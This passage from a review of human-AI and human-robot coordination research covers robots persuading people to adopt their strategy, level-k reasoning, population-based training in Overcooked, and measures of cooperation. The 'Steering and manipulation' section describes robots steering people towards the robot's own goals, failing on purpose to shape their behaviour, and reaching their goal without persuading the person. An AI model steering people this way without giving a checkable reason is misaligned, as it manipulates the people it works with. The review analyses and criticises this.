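The command group switched significantly more often than either of the other groups. The difference between those two, 60% and 79%, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was about the same with commands as with movement alone, but Nikolaidis and colleagues could not show that this was also true when the robot claimed to know best. Some participants doubted that claim, and one said that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me".

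The researchers wondered whether "I think" had made the robot sound unsure, so they tested "I know the best way of doing the task" with another 52 people. This time 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and trust did not improve.

Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the comparison as one between telling people how to act and telling them why, but "I know the best way" gives no reason. It doesn't mention the door or the sensor, and participants couldn't check it. The study shows that a specific request works better than an unsupported claim, but it doesn't show that people respond badly to explanations. The researchers suggest testing a more informative statement, such as one explaining that the robot can't see the door with its forward camera.

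The 100% figure also calls for caution because it includes people who switched after a single disagreement. They never heard the robot speak and responded only to its movements. Online workers who want to finish a short paid task may also follow an instruction more readily than someone carrying a real table through their own home.

### Why people refuse

People with the same $\alpha$ can refuse to switch to the robot's strategy for different reasons, so the robot cannot choose how to respond from $\alpha$ alone. One person may not see any benefit in the robot's strategy, another may see it but prefer their own, and a third may doubt that the robot is competent. The robot should show the first person the benefit and leave the second alone. With the third, it may first have to show that it is competent.

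The clearest evidence about unseen benefits comes from Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their experiment, 60 people cleared a table with a robot three times. The robot had two weaknesses that participants didn't know about. It could knock a bin off the table when it reached for a bottle, and it could not lift the farther bottle unless someone emptied the water out first. The score for each round was the number of objects that ended up in the bins:

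| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, a person who sees the result of a robot action has a 90% chance of learning the best response to that action, and learns nothing about the other actions. The robot may then do best by failing on purpose. If it tries to pick up both bottles in every round, the team can expect 0 points in the first round but about 7.6 over all three. Picking up only the nearer bottle gives about 6.8, and doing nothing gives 6. With only two rounds, the second round would not make up for the failure in the first, and the robot should do nothing.

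A rival version of the robot was built on the assumption that people would learn about all its weaknesses from one mistake. It began with the nearer bottle, then tried to lift both in the second round. In one setting, six of the ten people working with it had not emptied the farther bottle by then, because they had never seen the robot fail to lift it. When the robot failed to lift the farther bottle in the first round, 73% of people emptied it in the second, and everyone had by the third. In that setting, teams with the robot that failed at this lift first scored 42% more than teams with the rival version.

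This is good evidence that people change their behaviour when they see a reason to. We can learn little from it about preference or distrust, because few people would mind emptying a bottle and the experimenter confirmed that the robot had failed.

The evidence on distrust is weaker. In the repeated table task, people were more likely to switch if they trusted the robot more at the start or were less confident in their own ability. Participants rated their own trust and confidence, so other differences between them could explain the result. Among those who refused to switch, trust later rose, but so did self-confidence, and they had also seen the robot give way. None of these experiments isolates a preference for doing things one's own way.

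*Becoming Team Members*, a study of how people and robots learn from each other, notes that partners often adapt without realizing it. A person who switches to the AI's strategy may therefore be unable to explain why, which limits what researchers can learn from interviews.

A better test would change one cause at a time in the table task. Some participants would first watch the robot miss the door while facing the room, which would show them the benefit of turning the table. Others would watch it succeed or fail at an unrelated job, to change how competent it seemed. A third group would receive a small bonus for turning the table their own way, to strengthen their preference for it. Comparing the effects on $\alpha$ would show which cause mattered most.

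### Newer tests

Some recent experiments test how well a robot can adapt to people, rather than whether people switch to its strategy. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 people did a painting task for seven rounds with each of four systems, and they preferred the systems that adapted where the robot moved. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) tested a robot that tracks changes in a person's intentions, and participants rated the robot's adaptability.

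*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a task closer to the table example, with a robot and a person carrying an object together. The robot leads unless the person prefers a conflicting path and a measure of their stubbornness passes a threshold, in which case it follows. This measure can change during the task, unlike $\alpha$ in the original model. The researchers collected feedback from 20 people but used simulations to show that the method improved performance, so it is uncertain how much it would help a real pair.

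### Steering and manipulation

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a robot assistant from a robot that acts as an equal partner. The assistant pursues the person's goals, while the equal partner pursues its own reward, which differs from the person's because the robot may know something the person doesn't. The equal partner follows the person when insisting would take too long or reduce the person's trust too much.

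Those limits protect the team's performance and the person's goodwill, but they don't ensure that the robot's strategy is good for the person. In the hallway and arm experiments, the researchers set the robot's goal to conflict with whatever the participant had chosen, and about half of the participants switched anyway. The same method could steer people just as well towards a worse option if its designer misjudged the rewards or chose them to benefit someone else. High trust ratings would not reveal this, because participants gave them without knowing how the goals had been chosen.

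One reasonable way to separate guidance from manipulation is whether the person gets a reason they can check. The robot that failed to lift the bottle met this standard because people learned a true fact about it and could decide what to do, though some might object if they found out that it knew the lift would fail. The robot that claimed to know the best way did not give people a reason they could check.

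A robot can also reach its own goal without persuading the user. In the arm study's simulations, some users who never switched still ended up at the robot's preferred bottle. They had first moved the arm straight ahead, which suited either goal. By the time the robot inferred that they would not switch, the arm was so close to the robot's goal that the robot continued toward it.

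## Limited reasoning about each other's intentions

When a person and an AI can both adapt, each has to guess the other's next action, which may depend on what the other expects them to do. Level-k reasoning describes how many rounds of this guessing a player does. A level-0 player ignores the partner, a level-1 player models a level-0 partner, and a player at any higher level models a partner one level below.

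Planning depth counts steps into the future, while reasoning levels count steps of "what I think you think". A cook who plans a whole soup while ignoring the other cook plans far ahead but reasons at level 0. A cook who plans only the next action, but picks up an onion so that the partner will see it and follow, reasons at level 2.

In the standard model, the policy at each level is the best response to the policy one level below:

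$$\pi_k = \mathrm{BR}(\pi_{k-1})$$

Working out level 2 therefore requires working out level 1 first. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) applies this to a person and a robot controlling the same system. The level-0 person plans as if the robot contributed nothing, the level-1 robot plays its best response to that person, and higher levels alternate between person and robot.

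### Two cooks and two recipes

Suppose Ana and Ben can make either an onion salad or a tomato salad. They choose at the same time, without talking, and succeed only if they choose the same recipe. Ana prefers onion and Ben prefers tomato.

- A level-0 cook always makes their own favourite.
- A level-1 cook starts with their favourite, but assumes that the partner has a fixed recipe and so copies the partner's last choice.
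- A level-2 cook assumes that the partner will copy, so they keep making their favourite and wait for the partner to join in.

| Ana's level | Ben's level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | They never agree. |
| 0 | 1 | Ben switches, and they make onion salad from the second round. |
| 1 | 1 | They swap recipes every round and never agree. |
| 2 | 1 | Ben switches, and they make onion salad from the second round. |
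| 2 | 2 | Each waits for the other to switch, and they never agree. |

Reasoning at a higher level does not always improve the result. When Ana's partner reasons at level 1, she does just as well by ignoring him as by predicting that he will follow her. An observer who saw only her choices could not tell whether she was reasoning at level 0 or level 2.

Two level-1 cooks fail because both adapt at once. Ana makes onion while Ben makes tomato, then they trade places, then they trade back. A little inertia helps. If each cook switches with probability $s$ after a failure, the chance that exactly one of them switches is

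$$2s(1-s)$$

The chance of agreement is zero if both always switch, 18% if $s$ is 0.9 and 50% if $s$ is 0.5. If Ana stays put and only Ben may switch, the chance is $s$, so it is 90% when $s$ is 0.9. Real pairs of people and robots also ran into this problem in the pilot study by Nikolaidis and colleagues.

An AI should therefore hold still if its partner is about to adapt, and follow if its partner never will.

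### What people think the AI is trying to do

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give an example in which a person and an AI need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is closer to the person. If the AI expects the person to take the nearest tool regardless of what the AI does, it makes a long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person watches the AI and adjusts, the AI can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which is faster.

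The standard level-k model assumes that a level-0 player chooses the best actions for their own goal. Yu and colleagues replaced this player with a neural network that imitates people. They trained it on games in which 190 online workers moved around a grid towards assigned goals. It predicted 79% of moves by people whose games were not in the training data, compared with 45% for a model that always takes the shortest route.

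Their level-1 person assumes that the AI moves like this network and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal. After seeing the AI take actions $a_1$ to $a_t$ in situations $s_1$ to $s_t$, the person's belief that its goal is $g$ is

$$B(g) \propto \lambda(g)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1, g) \cdots \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

where $\lambda(g)$ is the belief before seeing any actions. Suppose the goal is either a star or a triangle, and people take a certain kind of step 60% of the time on the way to the star and 20% on the way to the triangle. One such step raises the belief in the star from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%.

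To test this model, Yu and colleagues showed 200 people 25 routes each and asked which of two goals the agent wanted. The new model matched 57.6% of their answers, while the standard level-1 model matched 49.8%, no better than chance.

Despite the improvement, the belief model fits people's answers poorly. People identified the true goal 59.4% of the time, so always predicting that they would be right would have matched more of their answers than the model did. The model was also overconfident. It scored 0.75 on cross-entropy, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, with lower scores being better. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, giving each goal a 50% chance every time would have scored 0.69.

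Because people were bad at reading ordinary routes, Yu and colleagues also trained agents to move in ways that revealed their goals. In a test with 300 people, participants identified the goals of ordinary agents 55% to 60% of the time. They did better with agents that earned a bonus for making their goals easy to infer, and best when the training used the new belief model.

### Do better beliefs make better teams?

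In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five agents. The person and the AI each had two possible goals on an eight-by-eight grid and earned points only if they reached matching goals, such as two stars, without colliding. One agent had trained by self-play, one with the imitation network and one with simulated level-1 people. The other two had trained with varied partners, an approach that the next section discusses.

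The agent trained with level-1 people scored highest, significantly above the one trained with the imitation network (p < 0.0001). A separate experiment with 300 people on a smaller grid had the same result. In one layout, the belief-trained agent first moved up, towards its star, and 10 of 12 people went to their star too. The self-play agent first moved down, which revealed little, and only 5 of 13 people reached the matching goal. In another layout, the two agents did about equally well.

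The model predicts people's guesses poorly, yet it produces a better partner. One likely reason is that an agent trained with partners who read its movements learns to make them clear. The guessing test used routes from agents without this training.

An agent earns less when it assumes the wrong level of reasoning in its human partner. The belief-trained agent earned an average of 0.77 with simulated people who inferred its goal, compared with 0.66 for the next best agent. With simulated people who ignored it, it earned 0.58, while the agent trained for such people earned 0.63.

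### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that an AI that makes no assumptions about its partner cannot always learn what works by trial and error if the partner is adapting too.

The first example involves a partner who holds grudges. Suppose matching recipes are worth 2 points, and Ben can also make a safe dish that is worth 1 point whatever Ana does. One possible Ben makes onion salad until Ana first makes tomato, then makes the safe dish forever. Another does the same with the recipes reversed. Ana cannot know which Ben she has, and trying one recipe permanently rules out matching him on the other. Her best plan is to pick a recipe at random and stick to it, which earns an average of 1.5 points instead of the 2 she could earn if she knew.

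The main theorem covers partners who forgive. Whatever has happened before, if Ana commits to one recipe from now on, her long-run average always settles at the same value for that recipe. There are $N$ recipes, and matching earns 1 point. For any learning method Ana might use, some forgiving partner exists with whom her long-run average falls short of what the best single recipe would have earned by at least

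$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. The shortfall is about 0.06 points with three recipes and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches half a point as $N$ grows.

The proof starts with two types of learner. The first type eventually settles on a recipe. Her partner chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled, and afterwards cooperates only on the recipe she was least likely to settle on. The second type never stops experimenting. Each time she tries a new recipe, her partner chooses at random for slightly longer than she is likely to persist. Every recipe would have worked if she had kept trying it, but she always gives up too soon. Combining the two partners' strategies extends the proof to learners who may do either.

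A real colleague would hardly behave like the partner in the proof, who knows Ana's learning method in advance and whose strategy, in the general case, may be impossible for any computer program to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could cooperate with every forgiving partner that is itself a program. The theorem rules out a guarantee of cooperation but does not imply that cooperation usually fails.

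A milder version of the problem occurs with ordinary learners. In fictitious play, a standard learning rule, a player responds to how often the partner has made each choice. If Ana has made onion salad 100 times and then changes to tomato, a partner using this rule will not follow until she has made tomato more than 100 times. She therefore needs more time to test a change when they have worked together for longer.

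Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that one solution is to limit how many levels deep partners reason about each other. Level-0 partners would have fixed habits, level-1 partners would adapt to fixed habits, and higher levels would reason about partners who adapt. Ana could then ignore partners whose behaviour makes no sense as a response to anything she might plausibly do, such as one who always holds out until just after she gives up.

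They leave proving a guarantee for this case to future work. Limiting the levels of reasoning may not be enough by itself. Fictitious play is a level-1 strategy in this sense, because it treats the partner as having fixed habits, and it can still take arbitrarily long to respond.

### How NestRL trains an agent in levels

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, turn the idea of levels into a training method. Their version of *Overcooked* has three salads, and each needs one ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen. The cooks have 40 time steps to deliver any one of them, and play five such episodes in a row with the same partner. Training has three stages:

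1. The researchers write three level-0 programs. Each always makes the same salad and ignores its partner.
2. They train level-1 agents with these programs. A level-1 agent does not know which program it has been given, so it has to watch and adapt.
3. They freeze ten level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent with them. It learns to work with partners who are adapting to it.

The agents took on the roles from the example with Ana and Ben without being told when to lead or follow. Level-1 agents committed to a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent committed before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and when it did, the partner's first ingredient fitted the same recipe 84% of the time.

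Biswas and colleagues tested the method with their own agent design and five others. All six summarise past play, but they differ in what they learn to predict about the partner. The table shows how often each design delivered a salad when paired with level-1 partners it had not trained with.

| Agent design | Trained with level-0 programs | Trained with level-1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
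| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |

Every design did better after training with adaptive partners, and three outperformed NestRL's own design, so the choice of training partners mattered more than the agent's design. The 63% comes from pairs of level-1 agents, which have the same problem as two cooks who both try to follow each other. The test favours the new method because the unfamiliar partners came from the same training process as the familiar ones.

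In a harder kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two. The level-2 agent learned to pick up an ingredient and watch how its partner responded. Partners took a median of 12 steps to fetch a usable ingredient if the agent's first ingredient suited them, and 29 if it did not. The agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for the other designs, although those had trained only with level-0 programs.

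Leading is easy when the partner can follow any lead. A language-model agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and had no training in the game succeeded in 89% of episodes in the three-recipe kitchen but only 33% in the harder kitchen.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Agents that learn together often develop private codes, like the colour hints of the Hanabi programs described earlier. Biswas and colleagues define a signalling convention as a solution that relies on an arbitrary code unrelated to the task and that fails with partners who follow any other solution. They prove that no agent in the hierarchy learns one if three assumptions hold:

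- The level-0 programs contain no signalling conventions.
- Each agent learns a policy that earns the highest possible average reward with the level below, which includes at least two policies that are equally likely to be its partner. Some single policy must also exist that forms an equilibrium with every one of them.
- The lower-level policies stay frozen while the agent learns.

The proof goes up one level at a time. Under the second assumption, the agent at each new level plays a best response to every partner in the level below. None of those partners uses a private code, and an agent with a private code can, by definition, succeed only with a partner who shares it. The new agent therefore cannot have one.

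The second assumption is hard to satisfy because an agent that starts without knowing its partner's recipe may waste steps finding out, so no single policy may be the best response to every partner. Training also rarely finds the exact optimum. Even so, the experiments support the same conclusion. Agents that learned together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others, while success rates for agents trained in levels fell by 5 to 28 percentage points.

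The theorem is about private codes and does not guarantee success with people or with every adaptive partner. Biswas and colleagues present their method as an answer to Loftin and Oliehoek's result, but the guarantee that Loftin and Oliehoek left to future work is still missing.

### NestRL with 25 people

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, an agent that had learned to identify which of its level-0 partners it was playing with. Teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE (p = 0.024). Delivery rates rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed about the same with PACE (p = 0.008 for the difference in trend). People rated NestRL more adaptive than PACE (4.42 vs. 2.56 out of 7, p = 0.018) and felt less rushed with it.

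PACE was the only rival to NestRL that people played with, and the version they played with had trained with level-0 programs. The researchers tested the other designs only in simulation. There, PACE trained with level-1 agents did as well as NestRL. The human result therefore supports training with adaptive partners more than it supports NestRL itself.

A stubborn agent that always makes the same salad would have been a useful comparison in the human study, since it also leads. If most people simply follow whoever moves first, it might have matched NestRL. In a second simulated game, where two agents had to collect a fruit together, level-1 agents succeeded 93% to 95% of the time with programs that always went for one kind of fruit, and 86% of the time with the level-2 agent. The level-2 agent was more flexible, because it also succeeded 94% of the time with the stubborn programs, whereas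 two stubborn programs set on different kinds of fruit would never go for the same one.

### Do people reason in levels?

Biswas and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework assumes partners adapt through recursive reasoning, which people may not do. They also do not model partners above level 2. The hallway participant who stood firm, expecting the robot to give way, was reasoning at level 2 about a robot that adapts to people. If a level-2 agent met this person, both might lead.

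Some evidence suggests that people reason beyond level 0. In the grid experiment by Yu and colleagues, a model that assigned the person a random goal predicted 61% of their moves, while one in which the person inferred the AI's goal predicted 73%. People were clearly responding to what the AI did, but the comparison does not show that they did so by modelling its intentions.

In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 online workers defended a six-node computer network for 40 rounds against an AI attacker that learned as it played. Each round, the participant chose one node to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. The researchers assumed that the participant was level 1 and the attacker level 0, and they state that they did not test this assumption.

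Half the participants also saw forecasts calculated from the attacker's level-0 policy. If people struggled mainly because they could not predict the attacker, the forecasts should have helped. People who saw them protected 85.9% of the data by value, and the others protected 85.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The study could have missed a modest benefit because the attacker could compromise at most one node per round, which kept all scores high, and because participants chose which version of the task to join.

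People showed a clearer tendency to return to a node after defending it successfully and to avoid it after a failure. With forecasts, they chose the same node again 36% of the time after a success and 13% after a failure, compared with about 17% if they had chosen at random. Aref and colleagues note that a habit of staying after a win and changing after a loss would explain this, and that habit doesn't require thinking about the attacker.

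The same habit of changing after a failure could be mistaken for level-1 reasoning in a team. With two recipes, changing after a failure is the same as copying the partner's last choice. With three, someone who models the partner as stubborn will go straight to the partner's recipe, while someone who merely changes will pick that recipe only about half the time. The three-recipe kitchen would therefore allow a direct test, and the participants in the *NestRL* study had already played trial rounds there with rule-based partners.

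Evidence from attackers and defenders may not carry over to teams, because a defender wants to be hard to predict, while a cook usually wants a partner to guess the cook's intentions correctly.

### Inferring a driver's level

An AI need not assume that everyone reasons at the same level if it can estimate each person's level from their actions. The quantal level-k model does this by adding random error to each level:

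$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_k(s,a)\big)$$

This is the Boltzmann model, except that $Q_k$ is the value of an action to someone who expects others to reason at level $k-1$. The unknowns are the person's level $k$ and their consistency $\beta$. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) applies such a model to driving data to infer both what drivers want and how they reason.

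A self-driving car can also act to find out another driver's level of reasoning. Suppose the car edges over to change lanes, and a level-0 driver would slow down for it 20% of the time and a level-1 driver 80%. If both levels are equally likely at first and the driver slows down, the probability of level 1 rises to 80%. If the car stays in the middle of its lane, drivers of both levels carry on as before, so the probability stays at 50%.

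*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) adds a reward for information about other drivers to a self-driving car's planning. In the CARLA driving simulator, the car completed necessary lane changes in dense traffic more often than a rival system, without being overly cautious.

A driver's reasoning level can be hard to distinguish from their consistency. When $\beta$ is near zero, every level predicts almost random behaviour, so watching an erratic driver for longer reveals little about their level. The model also has to include the right kinds of drivers. Someone who slows down for every nearby car out of habit would look like a level-1 reasoner, and the simulator results do not show how often real drivers do this.

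## Modelling human limits compared with training on many partners

An AI that has trained with enough different partners may not need a theory of human cognition. Suppose it has learned to play a cooking game with fast and slow cooks, cooks who walk clockwise or anticlockwise, and experts and beginners. A new person will probably resemble some partner from its training, and the AI doesn't have to work out why they play that way. Training on many partners is the main alternative to estimating a person's planning depth, memory or level of reasoning.

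Training on many partners also avoids a weakness of models that learn to imitate people from recorded games. An agent trained with such a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes by steering the game into situations that never occur in the recordings, where the model is least reliable.

### Building a population of partners

Most versions of this approach build on fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has three steps:

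1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Keep copies of each agent from early, middle and late in its training. The early copies play badly, so the population varies in skill as well as style.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

The new agent learns the policy $\pi_M$ with the highest average score over the population $P$:

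$$J(\pi_M) = E_{\pi_p \sim P}\left[\,S(\pi_M, \pi_p)\,\right]$$

Here $S(\pi_M, \pi_p)$ is the expected score with partner $\pi_p$. Training maximises the average of this score over partners, so the mix of partners matters. Suppose nine of ten partners are skilled and one is a beginner. A plan that earns 100 points with skilled partners and nothing with the beginner averages 90, which beats a plan that earns 80 with everyone. An agent that can't tell its partners apart will learn the first plan. If five of the ten were beginners, the first plan would average only 50 and the agent would learn the second. An agent with a memory can do better by watching its partner for a few steps before it chooses. Even so, whoever builds the population has to guess what people are like.

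Half-trained copies are a questionable model of human limits. They make mistakes because they have not finished learning the game, so they may wander about or hold a dish for no reason. A person with a short planning horizon may handle onions and dishes well but still miss what will happen ten steps later. This difference could matter, because in the chess experiments of Hamade and colleagues, agents built for one kind of weak partner did worse than an ordinary engine when paired with another kind of similar strength.

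### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Most population-trained agents practise in the same kitchen where researchers later test them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, CECP, starts with six self-play agents, each trained in many varied computer-generated kitchens. A new agent then trains with early, middle and late copies of all six, also in many kitchens. It also learns to predict the kitchen's next state from what it has seen and its own next action, which it can only do well by anticipating its partner's move.

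In the test with people, 73 participants each played one game with each of six agents, in random order. The games took place in one of two *Overcooked* kitchens and lasted 200 steps. The five rivals were:

- fictitious co-play;
- MEP and CoMeDi, two methods that push the training partners to differ more;
- PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner;
- CEC, which uses self-play in many kitchens.

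CECP scored significantly higher than all five on average over the two kitchens. It had never trained in either, whereas fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained in both. On a five-point questionnaire, people rated CECP as more adaptive and less frustrating than its rivals, and said it got in their way less.

CECP's success is more likely due to its many kitchens and its prediction task than to the variety of its partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each method's partners differed in their choices in the same situation. In both kitchens where people played, CECP's partners differed least of the four populations measured, and CoMeDi's differed most. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores in games between AI agents, though people did not play with that version.

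The CECP agent also learned about its partners' skill without being told to. From its internal state, the researchers could tell whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. When they applied the same test to games with people, the players it classed as late copies reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, though the relationship was weak.

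The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, it is holding an onion next to a pot with one onion in it, and a pot further up has two. With a well-trained partner, it drops the onion into the nearer pot and relies on the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it usually goes to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. This is close to skill-compatible play, and the agent learned it without any theory of human limits. But its estimate runs along a single scale from untrained to trained. Zhang and colleagues say it captures broad skill rather than a particular partner's intentions, so it would not distinguish a partner who plans only a few steps ahead from one who is slow at the controls.

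### Partner-aware skills

Another way to use a population is to give the agent a small set of routines and let it pick one to suit its partner. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an agent with two levels. The upper level chooses one of five or six routines, and the lower level carries it out until the upper level chooses again. During training, the agent earns a bonus when each routine leads to similar situations with different partners and different routines lead to different situations. Without this bonus, the routines tend to become the same.

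The training population had 16 self-play agents of varied style and skill. In the human test, 25 people signed up and 19 completed sessions with both this agent and HiPT, an earlier two-level agent.

| Kitchen | Score with HiPT | Score with the partner-aware agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 80.0 | 118.2 | 48% |
| Asymmetric advantages | 136.4 | 198.2 | 45% |
| Coordination ring | 46.0 | 60.0 | 30% |
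| Counter circuit | 40.0 | 62.5 | 56% |
| Forced coordination | 20.0 | 35.0 | 75% |

The gains in the last column are calculated from the scores, but the paper's text gives them as 22% to 47%. HiPT was also fairly easy to beat. Fictitious co-play had beaten it in all five kitchens when the partner was an imitation of human play, but people did not play with fictitious co-play. The researchers recorded scores and movements and report no ratings.

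*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes a different training bonus and a test with 24 people, but all ten of its average scores match those in the table, apart from rounding. Two groups playing with different agents would be very unlikely to produce the same ten averages, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

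### Rules that predict the partner

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, come closer to testing whether a partner model helps. They had the language model GPT-4o write two sets of if-then rules for *Overcooked*. The first predicts what the partner is doing now, such as that a partner who has just picked up an onion is probably taking it to a pot. The second uses this prediction to choose the agent's own job.

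The rules then go through ten rounds of revision. A program plays by them with a partner and records what happens, and the language model reads the record and suggests how to repair a faulty rule. The program keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the old one. In one kitchen, an early version sometimes fetched a dish too soon, when preparing the pot would have been more useful. Repairs to this and other rules raised the average score from 160 to 187.

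The researchers tested the rules with 20 volunteers. Nearly all were new to the game, and each had at least five practice rounds. The study protocol included no questionnaire. The rules had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and most of the differences from other agents were significant.

They also tested two simpler versions. In one, the language model predicted the partner's behaviour while writing the rules, but the finished rules did not use the prediction. In the other, the model made no prediction. With people, the full version did best and the version without any prediction did worst. With AI partners, the version that did not use its prediction during play beat the full version in six of ten tests, perhaps because the AI partners were harder to predict.

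Comparing versions of one agent gives better evidence than comparing agents that differ in many respects. The comparison supports the idea that predicting the partner helps, but it does not show a benefit from modelling human limits, because the rules treat a person who plans one step ahead the same as one who plans ten. They use what the partner is holding and what they did last. The sample was also small for five kitchens.

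### Partners with human biases

A designer can combine the two approaches by using a theory of human behaviour to create the training partners. Ordinary population training assumes that every partner is trying to maximise the team score. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* (2023), instead gives some partners rewards that reflect other preferences.

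Tests of the method with people included a kitchen where onion soup was always the better choice because the tomatoes were far away. People varied in which ingredient they favoured. Agents trained in the usual way acted as if their partners would use onions, and often added one to a pot that already had tomatoes in it. This is good evidence that a population of training partners can leave out ordinary human behaviour, but what was left out here was a preference, and the method does not represent a limit on planning.

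In the workshop study *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024) built known human biases into the training partners. A co-author's project page, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists three examples: confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), anchoring (staying too close to a first estimate) and loss aversion (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain). An agent then learned its best response to the whole group. Bansal and colleagues report better results in *Overcooked* than with populations that lacked these biases. Their abstract mentions no test with people, so the study offers no clear evidence that the biased partners resemble people closely enough to help.

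The same method would also work for a short planning horizon, which is not one of those three biases. A designer could add partners that search one, two or three steps ahead, and the agent would learn to handle them without calculating how far ahead any of them plans. A mistaken theory of human planning would probably do less harm here than in an agent that relies on it completely, because the population would still include the other partners. But it would take up training time and shift the average partner towards behaviour that real people don't show.

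### Why the score is not enough

Researchers usually compare these agents by team score, which does not show how much the partners helped each other. Suppose two agents each earn 80 points with the same person, but when the person stands still, the first earns 60 and the second earns 20. The first agent's score comes mostly from its own fast cooking, while the second depends on the person and makes good use of their help. If a population-trained agent outscores one that models human limits, it could simply be cooking faster.

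In most kitchens, Ahmad and colleagues subtracted 20 points from their agent's training reward whenever its partner delivered a soup, as much as the team earns for a delivery. They wanted the agent to take on complementary jobs, but the penalty also gave it a reason to deliver the soup itself. Some of the agent's higher score with people may have come from that.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (*Who is Helping Whom?*, 2026) measured cooperation directly by counting pairs of actions in which one partner makes the other's action possible, such as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. A pair counts as constructive if the object ends up contributing to the goal and the partners aren't just passing it back and forth.

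The study tested four population-trained agents: fictitious co-play, MEP, Hidden-Utility Self-Play and COLE. Thirty-one people took part in the final study, after a pilot with five. In one kitchen, the partners had to pass objects to each other to make any soup. In the other, either partner could make soup alone, although passing onions across the middle counter was faster.

| Agent | Score, help optional | Constructive pairs, help optional | Score, help required | Constructive pairs, help required |
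|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

When help was required, teams that scored more also cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.81. When it was optional, the correlation was only 0.19, so the score was a very poor measure of cooperation. This was even clearer when agents played with copies of themselves. In the optional kitchen, COLE and Hidden-Utility Self-Play both scored 120, but COLE averaged about 10 constructive pairs and Hidden-Utility Self-Play about 2. With people, COLE scored highest when help was optional, and Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored highest when it was required.

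The agents often failed to respond to help. In the optional kitchen, they ignored between 70% and 98% of the openings that people gave them, compared with 37% to 41% in the other kitchen. Some of these openings may not have been offers, because the measure counts an onion left on a counter even if the person only wanted to free their hands. To check this, Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a program that deliberately left onions on the counter for them. COLE ignored 89% of these openings and MEP 76%, while the other two agents ignored all of them.

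Two cooks with low interdependence may be following a sensible plan to keep out of each other's way, but the measure doesn't count this in their favour. A partner who works separately might even be better for someone who finds the game hard to follow. The measure is therefore most useful alongside the score.

An agent can also learn to cooperate more if its training rewards it for doing so. In preliminary simulations, Biswas and colleagues gave three of the agents a bonus for constructive pairs during training. The number of such pairs rose, and the task score stayed about the same. They have not yet shown that people work better with these agents.

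### Language models as partners

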